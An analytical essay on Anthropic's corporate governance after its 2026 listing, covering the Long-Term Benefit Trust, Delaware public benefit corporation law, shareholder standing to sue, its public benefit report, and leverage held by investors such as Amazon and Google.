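Shareholders want money, so a company can tie its chief executive's pay to the share price, and shareholders can replace directors who do badly. Neither method works on guardians, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay a bonus for it and investors cannot vote guardians out. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of others but answer only to themselves.

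Such guardians may cost investors a great deal and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, an outcome that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". If guardians hurt investors but advanced the mission, the arrangement would arguably have worked as intended.

### The Ben & Jerry's board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000. It agreed to give the subsidiary an unusual board to secure the deal.

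Unilever filled two of the 11 seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine, elected one another, and could lose their seats only if a majority of them agreed. They were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

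Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected in 2008. The social priorities written into the deal included sustainability, charity and opposition to genetically modified ingredients.

Anuradha Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's board in 2018. Activists were already pressing the company to stop sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license at the end of 2022 because sales in those territories were inconsistent with its values.

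The chief executive had added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors had not wanted that promise and publicly accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prevented a company from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so ending sales in the territories meant leaving Israel altogether.

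At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued both companies. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into underperforming companies and pressing them to change, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

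Unilever had settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. His license had been about to expire, but he could now sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, but the two sides fought over which groups should receive the money. The directors sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two colleagues, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a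 court for permission to challenge the new rules.

### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter see double trouble here, because the directors harmed Unilever's investors and ended up making permanent the sales they had tried to stop. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.)

The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, so the boycott probably does not explain the whole $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but more factors could have contributed over that longer period. Jope had also faced criticism of the company's performance.

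The defeat of Ben & Jerry's social mission is at least as good an argument for stronger guardians as for weaker ones. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) presents the company as a subsidiary whose social purpose was at the mercy of an unchecked parent, Unilever. The independent directors did not control the staff, and Unilever transferred the Israeli business without their consent. With more power, the directors could have ended the sales they opposed, whatever one thinks of that goal. But stronger directors might also have cost Unilever's shareholders more.

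The Ben & Jerry's case is more useful for showing how a mission can change over time. Fried and Reiter point out that nobody in 2000 would have expected the directors' successors to fight their parent company over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They argue that the boycott went beyond the historical mission in the merger agreement and was hardly "nonpartisan", as the company's charter required. Anthropic's public benefit is much broader than Ben & Jerry's list of priorities. Trustees appointed 20 years from now could interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity" to include a cause that today's founders and investors never imagined.

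Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the other case of double trouble, because dismissing Sam Altman nearly wiped out investors and, after he returned, several researchers known for caution left to start competing companies. In their account, the directors apparently acted at least partly out of concern for safety. However, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. If the review was right, the episode is weaker evidence about what happens when directors put a mission first. Nobody can estimate how likely a third failure is from only two, both open to other explanations.

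### Whether Wall Street has a veto

According to Gioino's headline, Wall Street can veto Anthropic's safety mission. Fried and Reiter claim more narrowly that investors can use the shareholder override to end the trust, but not to block a particular decision about an AI model. They expect fear of the override to restrain the trustees. Fried told Gioino that the trustees could push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

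Fried and Reiter also explain why investors might not use the override when the stakes are highest. They doubt that most stockholders would strongly oppose caution if humanity were really in danger, and they think those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. In their view, stockholders are most likely to act against trustees whom others also consider unreasonable. This assumes broad agreement about the danger, but the trustees might believe a model could cause a catastrophe while investors see only an unproven theory and a lost year of revenue.

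Fried and Reiter conclude that Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to suffer double trouble. They give two reasons besides the override: the trustees never have to ignore profit, and they elect only part of the board. They accept, however, that weaker guardians are more likely to do too little. Fried also acknowledged to Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet faced a real test.

Some investor protections have changed since the paper appeared in May 2026. The charter that Fried and Reiter read said that matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors might need approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. The trust elects four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors could not have settled those matters alone. According to loops, the rule had disappeared from the charter by October, although the agreement probably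 still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers.

Fried and Reiter also expected new share sales to dilute the co-founders' stakes and make it harder for them to obstruct the override. Instead, the founders gained 50.1% of general shareholder votes at the listing. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, outside investors may need the founders' help to use the override, which was designed to protect stockholders in general.

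### What shareholders give up

Directors who don't have to fear a shareholder vote may tolerate poor management as well as costly safety measures, and outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart. A chief executive could call a failed project an investment in the mission, and shareholders who disagreed would have little power to act.

Nasdaq rules normally require an independent nominating and governance committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company." Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, so an executive now helps oversee the governance of the board that supervises management. The plan to stagger board elections after most founders leave would also slow down dissatisfied shareholders.

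RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) complained before the listing that the trust gives management unusually broad control. The complaint blurs the difference between the managers and the trustees, but it is stronger now that the founders, two of whom run the company, hold so many votes. In Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic’s new ad* (2026), Alon-Beck, a law professor, similarly asked who has the legal authority and the accountability to settle conflicts between mission and profit. Fried told Gioino that the structure can also slow a fast-moving business day to day, because managers and investors need the agreement of the trust or its directors.

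Defenders of the trust reply that ordinary shareholder control would defeat its purpose, because investors could replace the whole board after an expensive safety decision. The author and investor Eric Ries made a similar argument in June 2026. According to Snappr's *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*, he said that shareholder-driven funding erodes a company's founding principles and urged AI companies to adopt other forms of oversight before investor pressure makes that too difficult. Variant's *AI Governance*, which gives a venture investor's view, lists separating control from financial gain as one of two controls that work.

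The record of separating votes from profits is less encouraging for a company like Anthropic. Fried and Reiter note that Bosch and Patagonia do this, but neither has outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the trust that controls Hershey uses the company's income to support a school, and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk uses its share of profits for research and other causes, so both want the company to make money. None of the four shows how outside shareholders would react if the controlling body's mission required them to give up large profits.

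Supporters also say that buyers knew the terms. That is a good answer to someone who read the registration statement and bought shares in November, but it is less convincing for people who sought a stake earlier through intermediaries. RealClearMarkets warns that some of them may have bought interests with little enforceable connection to Anthropic. Savers in funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will soon own the shares without having chosen them. Even buyers who knowingly accepted the risk of bad trustees would still suffer if those trustees did badly.

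Roberto Tallarita's work suggests that giving shareholders more power would be the wrong remedy, at least for the mission. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) discussed with him what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts starkly with profit. According to Fried and Reiter, his earlier research with Lucian Bebchuk traced directors' preference for shareholders to how companies appoint and pay them. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in 2023. Making every director answerable to investors would restore the incentive that the trust weakens. Tallarita doubted in 2023 that even creative structures could restrain the profit motive at companies that need so much cash.

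### Who speaks for the public

Unhappy shareholders can at least sell their shares, but someone who loses a job to an AI model, or is harmed by an attack planned with its help, may never have had any dealings with Anthropic. Members of the public do not vote for the trustees or the directors, and Delaware law gives them no right to sue directors for neglecting the public benefit.

Trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped select the first group. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The public cannot easily check, because the trust does not have to make public filings and, as loops noted, its governing agreement is secret.

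Outsiders may not know whom to hold responsible. Frazier did not recall seeing any explicit statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board has the final say on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. At OpenAI, an agreement with California's attorney general expressly allows a safety committee to halt a release. Voters elect the attorney general, which gives them a distant connection to that decision. But Tallarita has warned that state attorneys general are often too busy and understaffed to police such duties well.

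Bhaskar Chakravorti complained in a Fortune commentary that Anthropic spent 69,800 words in its registration statement on AI's risks to investors and said little about the risks to everyone else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that neither buying shares nor paying for Claude gives people much influence over its safety rules or acceptable uses.

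The obvious reply is that humanity as a whole has no way to elect trustees. Shareholders would be poor substitutes, because they vote in proportion to their shares and profit from products whose risks fall partly on other people. Even if trustees with no money at stake represent those people imperfectly, an ordinary company would not represent them at all.

This is a reasonable defense of the trust as an improvement on ordinary corporate governance, but it does not give the trustees a public mandate. They may sincerely misjudge what people want, for example by restricting a medical use of AI that most patients would accept, and the patients could not remove them. Publishing the trust agreement, as Stein-Perlman asked, would at least let outsiders see who can challenge the trustees, without making the trustees less independent of investors.

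### Whether only public law can fill the gap

Some critics think a company cannot make itself accountable to the public by redesigning its own board. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) takes this view furthest, proposing public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. The government could then limit the resources spent on training AI models based on the costs and benefits to the public. The essay dismisses the idea that the companies' governance makes them put mission before profit. Even on paper, Anthropic's directors are only required to balance the two. Public ownership would make AI development answerable to American voters, but they are a small part of humanity.

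Fried and Reiter also argue against relying on guardians because, if one company gives up a profitable project for its mission, rivals without guardians will rush to take it over. They advise regulators not to count on most companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, or at least strong ones. But they also say government has limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, so they understand why guardians inside AI companies might benefit society.

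Anthropic itself justified the trust in 2023 partly by saying that law had not caught up with AI. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a slowdown conditional on agreement from AI developers elsewhere in the world and a way to enforce it. Until those conditions are met, Anthropic's leaders and directors will continue to decide how fast the company develops AI.

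Anthropic has also tried to shape the law. A draft federal bill it wrote leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another proposal for federal AI rules. He was not convinced it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic can therefore support regulation and still want fewer regulators, and a single national standard would also suit its business.

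Even a strong law would leave many decisions to the company. Lawmakers can require tests and forbid certain releases, but they cannot foresee every model or every use. Trustees, directors and founders would still decide how much caution to add to the legal minimum, and the public would have no vote on who they are.

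## What public benefit corporation law requires and who can enforce it

Public benefit corporation law requires Anthropic's directors to balance the public's interests against shareholders' without ranking them, and only shareholders can sue over how directors do so. This is less demanding than the promise to put humanity first that news coverage often credits to Anthropic. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that the stock market listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

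Delaware created the public benefit corporation on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practicing lawyers by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the current rules in eight short sections, numbered 361 to 368. Otherwise, a public benefit corporation follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation.

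### The duty to balance

Under section 365, the board "shall" balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The word "shall" makes this an obligation, so a board whose minutes proved it had considered only revenue would be in breach.

But the statute does not assign weights or minimums to the three interests. A company's testers might want three more months with a new model when waiting would cost $1 billion in sales. One board might release the model now because hospitals are eager to use it, while another might wait because the tests have turned up something worrying. Both could have balanced the three interests, and neither would have to prove that it reached the right answer.

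This explains why Anthropic and its lawyers have described the rule in two ways. On the cover of the 2026 registration statement, Anthropic says it is "required to balance" the three interests. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the corporate form makes balancing "legally permissible", and Morley and colleagues wrote that it "allows" the board to pursue all three. Both descriptions are accurate, because the law requires directors to consider each interest but lets them reach almost any honest conclusion.

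A 2010 Delaware case about an ordinary corporation shows what this permission adds. eBay owned a minority stake in craigslist, the classified advertising site. The two men who controlled craigslist had adopted a defensive plan, partly to protect its community-minded culture from eBay after their deaths. The court struck the plan down, reasoning that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot pursue such a goal unless it eventually produces value for stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, can admit that a decision will cost stockholders money and defend it on other grounds.

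Most safety decisions do not need the legal protection that public benefit status gives directors. Any board can argue that careful testing prevents lawsuits and protects the company's reputation, and courts seldom question that reasoning. That protection matters for decisions that directors could not honestly describe as good for shareholders even in the long run, such as permanently abandoning a profitable line of research because it is too dangerous.

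### How the statute protects directors

Under section 365, a director's balancing decision satisfies the duties owed to stockholders and the corporation if the director is informed, the director is disinterested (free of a conflict of interest), and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win on the last test, a shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with the board, which is very hard when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is.

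The requirement to be informed is probably the most useful of the three for safety. Directors who approved a release without asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests would be in a weak position if the model later caused a disaster. They would be in a much stronger position if they had read and discussed the results and then approved the release anyway. The law therefore gives boards a reason to ask for safety information, but little reason to act on it in any particular way.

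Under section 365, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing stockholders' interests against the public benefit. A director with $10 million of Anthropic stock could vote for a lucrative release and still count as disinterested. The trustees are not allowed to own shares, but the statute does not extend that rule to the directors they elect.

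Directors are also unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse them from paying for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director's failure to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A company could therefore write a stricter rule into its charter.

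### What changes in a takeover

A takeover offer makes it hard for directors to conceal a loss to shareholders with claims about long-term value, because shareholders can compare the bid with the market price. This is why Gadinis thinks Twitter's directors could not refuse Elon Musk's bid, which was far above their advisers' valuation.

He may overstate the rule slightly. In 2011 a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, continue to block a cash offer. But Airgas's directors argued that the price was too low, and Twitter's directors could hardly have argued that given their advisers' valuation.

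If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have argued that selling to Elon Musk would harm public debate. Ortutay writes that the law could have required them to consider factors beyond shareholder value. They could still have studied Musk's plans, decided that the premium outweighed the risk, and sold him the company.

Public benefit corporation status also gives directors more choice between buyers. Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share in cash and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $90 and promises to keep it. Delaware courts expect an ordinary board selling the company for cash to seek the best price reasonably available, but a public benefit corporation's board may accept either offer. At Anthropic, the founders' votes already make a hostile bid very difficult, so this freedom would matter mainly if the founders wanted to sell.

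### Who can sue

Section 365 bars the public from suing directors over how they weigh its interests. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or in how the company behaves. If criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue Anthropic's directors for giving its interests too little weight. It might be able to sue the company under other laws, such as negligence law.

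Under Section 367, only shareholders who hold a minimum stake, individually or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At the Series G valuation of $380 billion, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $7.6 billion, or a quarter of the money raised in that round. By May, when the valuation reached $965 billion, it was worth about $19.3 billion. Both figures are rough because private valuations usually count more than the outstanding shares. Only a few very large investors could have met the minimum alone.

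The listing greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must hold either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million worth of Anthropic was 24,097 shares, roughly one in every 750,000 on the larger share count. A group of 241 people could have met the test by each buying 100 shares for $8,300. At the December 3 closing price of $121.04, 16,524 shares would have been enough. At the February valuation, the minimum stake was worth $7.6 billion, 3,800 times as much as the current minimum.

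Shareholders of ordinary corporations can bring derivative suits even more easily. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits at ordinary corporations, so someone with a single share can bring one. The extra duty that the legislature gave public benefit corporations is therefore harder to enforce than ordinary duties.

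The rules for ordinary derivative suits also apply. Plaintiffs generally must have owned shares when the disputed conduct occurred, so a campaign group could not buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and bring a derivative suit over it. Plaintiffs must also ask the board to act first, or explain why asking would be pointless.

The trust appears unable to bring a balancing suit. According to Ortutay, the Class T stock is a single share with no economic rights. It therefore falls far short of both 2% of the shares and $2 million in value, and the trustees own no other stock. If Anthropic's directors neglected the mission, the trustees would have to persuade them, replace them or rely on rights in the trust's private agreements.

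Replacing the directors may be harder than the trust's nominal majority suggests. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. For this reason, Gadinis warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

### Why more potential plaintiffs may not mean more victories

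Since the listing, thousands of investors have probably gained the right to sue over the balancing duty. The standard directors must meet has not changed, and informed directors without conflicts will usually meet it.

Suing may not be worth the cost either. Suppose Anthropic released a model too early, customers loved it, the share price rose, and criminals then used the model to harm people unconnected with the company. The corporation might have lost nothing, so a derivative suit might recover nothing, and the victims would not receive any money it did recover. A court order stopping the release would be more useful, but shareholders would have to learn of the danger beforehand, and outsiders seldom know the results of a company's internal tests.

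Not every suit would favor safety. Shareholders' financial interests are one of the three interests that directors must balance, so an investor could sue them for giving up too much profit. Among people who bought shares to make money, that complaint may be more common than one about safety. The lower threshold helps both kinds of investor equally, and section 365 protects directors against both.

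Shareholders can also seek compensation under federal securities law if Anthropic's false statements cause them losses, and the $2 million minimum does not apply. An investor might sue if Anthropic described its safety testing falsely and the share price fell when the truth came out. This gives the company a reason to be accurate about safety, though the law protects investors' money rather than the people an unsafe model might harm.

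Gadinis thinks openness could matter as much as the formal safeguards. A listed company must publish regular accounts, and he expects Anthropic to answer many more questions from investors, partly because it wants their trust. But those investors will mostly ask about risks to their own money. The existing kind of prospectus grew out of the railway manias, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second kind that also covers the risks to everyone else.

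### How easily a company can leave the form

Public benefit corporations can become ordinary ones, and Delaware has made this easier. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on appraisal rights and the votes needed for certain charter amendments and mergers. Appraisal rights let shareholders who oppose a change ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it. The Delaware General Assembly's original act extended these rights to some charter amendments as well as mergers. The current section 363 covers only mergers with nonprofits.

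A company that wants to drop its public benefit now follows the general rule for amending a charter. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Anthropic's founders hold enough general votes to supply a bare majority by themselves, but the trust-elected directors could refuse to propose the change if they stayed united. The legal form would therefore be weakest as a backup for the trust if the trust had already lost its influence over the board.

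Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, so its leaders would need a formal vote to remove it. They could still follow it less closely in practice, with little risk of losing in court.

### Other listed public benefit corporations

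Few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and Ortutay describes all of them as much smaller than Anthropic. Her examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, which required its shareholders' approval.

Veeva's conversion suggests that shareholders do not always see becoming a public benefit corporation as a threat to their returns, even though it generally shifts power from them to the board. But the public benefits such companies provide are often cheap and good for business. Warby Parker gives away glasses as it sells them, and Lemonade donates part of its unclaimed premiums to charities its customers choose. Both programs have fairly predictable costs and may attract customers.

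The share prices of these companies are poor evidence about the public benefit corporation form, since sales, losses and interest rates also move them. None of the three sells a product whose release could endanger the public, so their directors have probably never faced a decision like whether to hold back Anthropic's best model.

### Anthropic's report on its own progress

At least every two years, section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement with four parts:

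- The objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.
- The standards the board has adopted for measuring progress.
- Facts, based on those standards, about whether the company has met its objectives.
- An assessment of its success.

The company does not have to publish this statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise. The board also chooses the objectives and standards for judging the company.

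Anthropic goes further than the minimum in two ways. It has published its 2026 *Public Benefit Report* for anyone to read, and it plans to issue a new one every year. Anthropic organizes the report around five goals, which it calls pillars:

- **The technical problems of AI safety are solved.** Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- **AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.** Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulation enforces.
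- **AI strengthens democracy and global stability.** Democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
- **AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.** AI produces unprecedented economic growth, which helps every person pursue a good life.
- **AI's benefits are shared by everyone.** The benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

All five describe the state of the world, so they are ambitious but hard to use as tests of one company. Democracies might lead in AI because of US government decisions that Anthropic had no part in, or a rival might cause a disaster despite Anthropic's best efforts. Daniela Amodei partly acknowledges this difficulty in her foreword, writing that Anthropic directly controls some outcomes and can achieve others only with governments and other organizations.

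Her evidence is more concrete than the pillars. The World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude while responding to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and now produces its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

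These claims are better evidence than general statements about helping humanity because the organizations involved could confirm or dispute them. But they describe benefits of using Claude, which an ordinary company selling the same model could also list, so they don't show how Anthropic's directors balanced the public interest against profit. To judge that, readers would need to know what the company gave up for the public's sake and what harm its products did.

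Anthropic acknowledges that its mission and its business overlap. In October 2026 it announced a fund for public causes, to which it would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders agreed. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that most of its other work for the mission stays inside the company because it also has "for-profit value". That work, which includes safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, can do a great deal of good, but a profit-seeking rival might do much of it too.

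### Who defines success

Anthropic's report gives the company's verdict on all five pillars under the heading "Our assessment". The trust's closing commentary could be a useful check on management's account, but the company chose the goals the trustees comment on.

Kreps doubts that people inside the industry would choose the right goals. She told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and that they might not even ask the right questions about how to measure the public benefit. A company that expects AI to cure diseases and create enormous wealth will naturally look for those benefits, and it may overlook people who would have preferred slower change.

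The pillars give her objection some support. Many people outside democracies might reject the goal of a democratic lead in AI, or at least want a say in it. Unprecedented economic growth would also greatly benefit a company that sells AI. Both goals may be right, but the people affected by Anthropic's work did not choose them, and Delaware law did not require Anthropic to consult those people.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its purpose once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared the versions of Anthropic's charter that Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording gives directors a better argument for delaying a product that people want today, but it also makes their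 choices harder to judge because nobody can yet observe the long-term effects.

A published list of goals at least makes it harder for Anthropic to change them quietly. If it reports every year, readers can see whether it drops a measure that has begun to look bad. This will matter most if competition makes safety more expensive. Kreps expects open Chinese models to answer questions that Anthropic's models refuse, and she wonders whether American companies will then reconsider some of their restrictions. The statute would let a company that loosened its restrictions present wider access to AI as a public benefit.

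Outside evaluators could answer part of the objection. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

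These figures are much narrower than the five pillars, so they are easier to check. Evaluators could establish whether Anthropic oversees its agents as well as it claims to, even if nobody can measure its contribution to human flourishing. But under the statute, a bad finding would not oblige the board to change course. The evaluators would have to convince the directors or rely on shareholders with at least $2 million of stock to sue.

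## What investors can do through contracts, lending and supply

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also lend it money, rent it computers and sell its models, so they can put pressure on the company without suing its directors or voting on them. Their contracts are also much more exact than the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, which doesn't specify how much weight the public should get. If Anthropic is late paying for computers, the supplier can calculate how much it owes, and being a public benefit corporation doesn't excuse Anthropic from paying.

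### The Series G investors

Anthropic named 39 investors when it announced the Series G in February 2026, without saying how much each had invested or on what terms. They fall into five rough groups:

| Kind | Investors | What they usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign funds | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority | Long-term returns for a state, sometimes with technology or jobs for its economy |
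| Hedge funds and trading firms | Coatue, D. E. Shaw Ventures, Altimeter, Appaloosa, D1 Capital, Jane Street, Whale Rock, XN | A rising price and the freedom to sell |
| Asset managers, private equity firms and banks | Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, Blackstone, Fidelity, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley, Sands Capital, TowerBrook, TPG | Returns for clients, and regular financial information |
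| Venture and growth investors | Accel, Addition, Alpha Wave, AMP PBC, Bessemer, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Greenoaks, ICONIQ, Insight, Lightspeed, Menlo, NX1, Sequoia | A large gain when the company lists or a buyer acquires it |
| Strategic investors | Microsoft, Nvidia | Sales of chips and cloud services, as well as a return |

Some firms fit more than one group. Coatue runs hedge funds and backs private companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* describes MGX as a technology investment fund.

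Together the 39 investors bought a little under 8% of the company, or about 0.2% each on average. Investors with stakes that small usually negotiate rights that they exercise as a group. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists decisions that typically need approval from a majority of preferred shares, including mergers, asset sales, winding up the company, paying dividends, and issuing new shares that rank equally with or ahead of the existing ones. Such rights protect investors from a bad financial deal, but they would not let investors order Anthropic to release a model or forbid it from doing so.

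Investors may have more influence if the company expects them to invest again. GIC (2026) described its Series G investment as part of a "lifecycle" approach, since it had already invested a significant sum in the $13 billion Series F. In May it was one of six firms that co-led Series H (GIC, 2026), and five of the six had also invested in February. A company that raises money every few months has reason to keep these investors satisfied, whether or not a contract requires it.

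### The preferred shareholders' director

Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, whom loops identifies as Yasmin Razavi. She is a partner at Spark Capital, which led the Series C in 2023.

The 61% rule in earlier charters gave Razavi a say over matters listed in the investors' rights agreement unless 61% of the directors agreed without her, so she never had an absolute veto. The threshold is just above 60%, the share that three directors make up on the five-seat board Anthropic originally planned. Three trust-elected directors on that board could have carried an ordinary vote, but on these matters they would also have needed either Razavi or a fourth director. On a board of seven, five directors are enough to act without her.

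By October 2026 the charter gave Razavi only a narrower power over dilution, the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares. The board could create certain kinds of stock without her approval, such as stock for a new employee option plan, but doing so would trigger anti-dilution terms. These terms usually let preferred shareholders convert into more common shares than before, which shrinks everyone else's stake.

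Anthropic filed the investors' rights agreement with its registration statement on October 26. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits, along with the trust agreement, which was still private when loops called for its publication earlier that month.

Investors' rights agreements mostly follow a common pattern. The American venture capital trade association, NVCA (2024), publishes a model version that gives investors three main rights: to make the company register their shares for sale to the public, to receive certain information, and to buy shares in later offerings. The right to information may matter most in a safety dispute, because an investor who sees disappointing figures early can complain before the board commits to a decision.

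Preferred shares converted into common shares at the listing, so preferred shareholders no longer elect a director of their own. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes for every director the trust does not elect, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An outside investor who wants a seat needs the support of the founders or the trustees.

### Suppliers that own shares

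Amazon and Google own much more of Anthropic than any investor in the table is likely to. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

Amazon began investing in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in installments, according to Fortune (2026). Its total has since risen to about $18 billion. Part of that money bought convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the final prospectus, reports that Amazon's notes have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. At the offer price of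 $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion.

The contract restricts conversion of Amazon's notes once its stake reaches 12%. Amazon's 14.6% is already above that, so the contract probably measures the stake against a larger count of shares. At the listing, notes converted into about 293 million shares. The rest can convert at the end of any quarter when there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever remains at maturity. Converting all the notes would raise Amazon's holding to 23.6%.

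This cap does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon. Amazon could have waived it for the listing but chose not to. The cap also doesn't reduce how much Amazon gains or loses when Anthropic's value changes, because the unconverted notes rise and fall with the share price too. If a safety delay had cut the share price 10% from $83, Amazon's shares and notes together would have lost about $29 billion in value.

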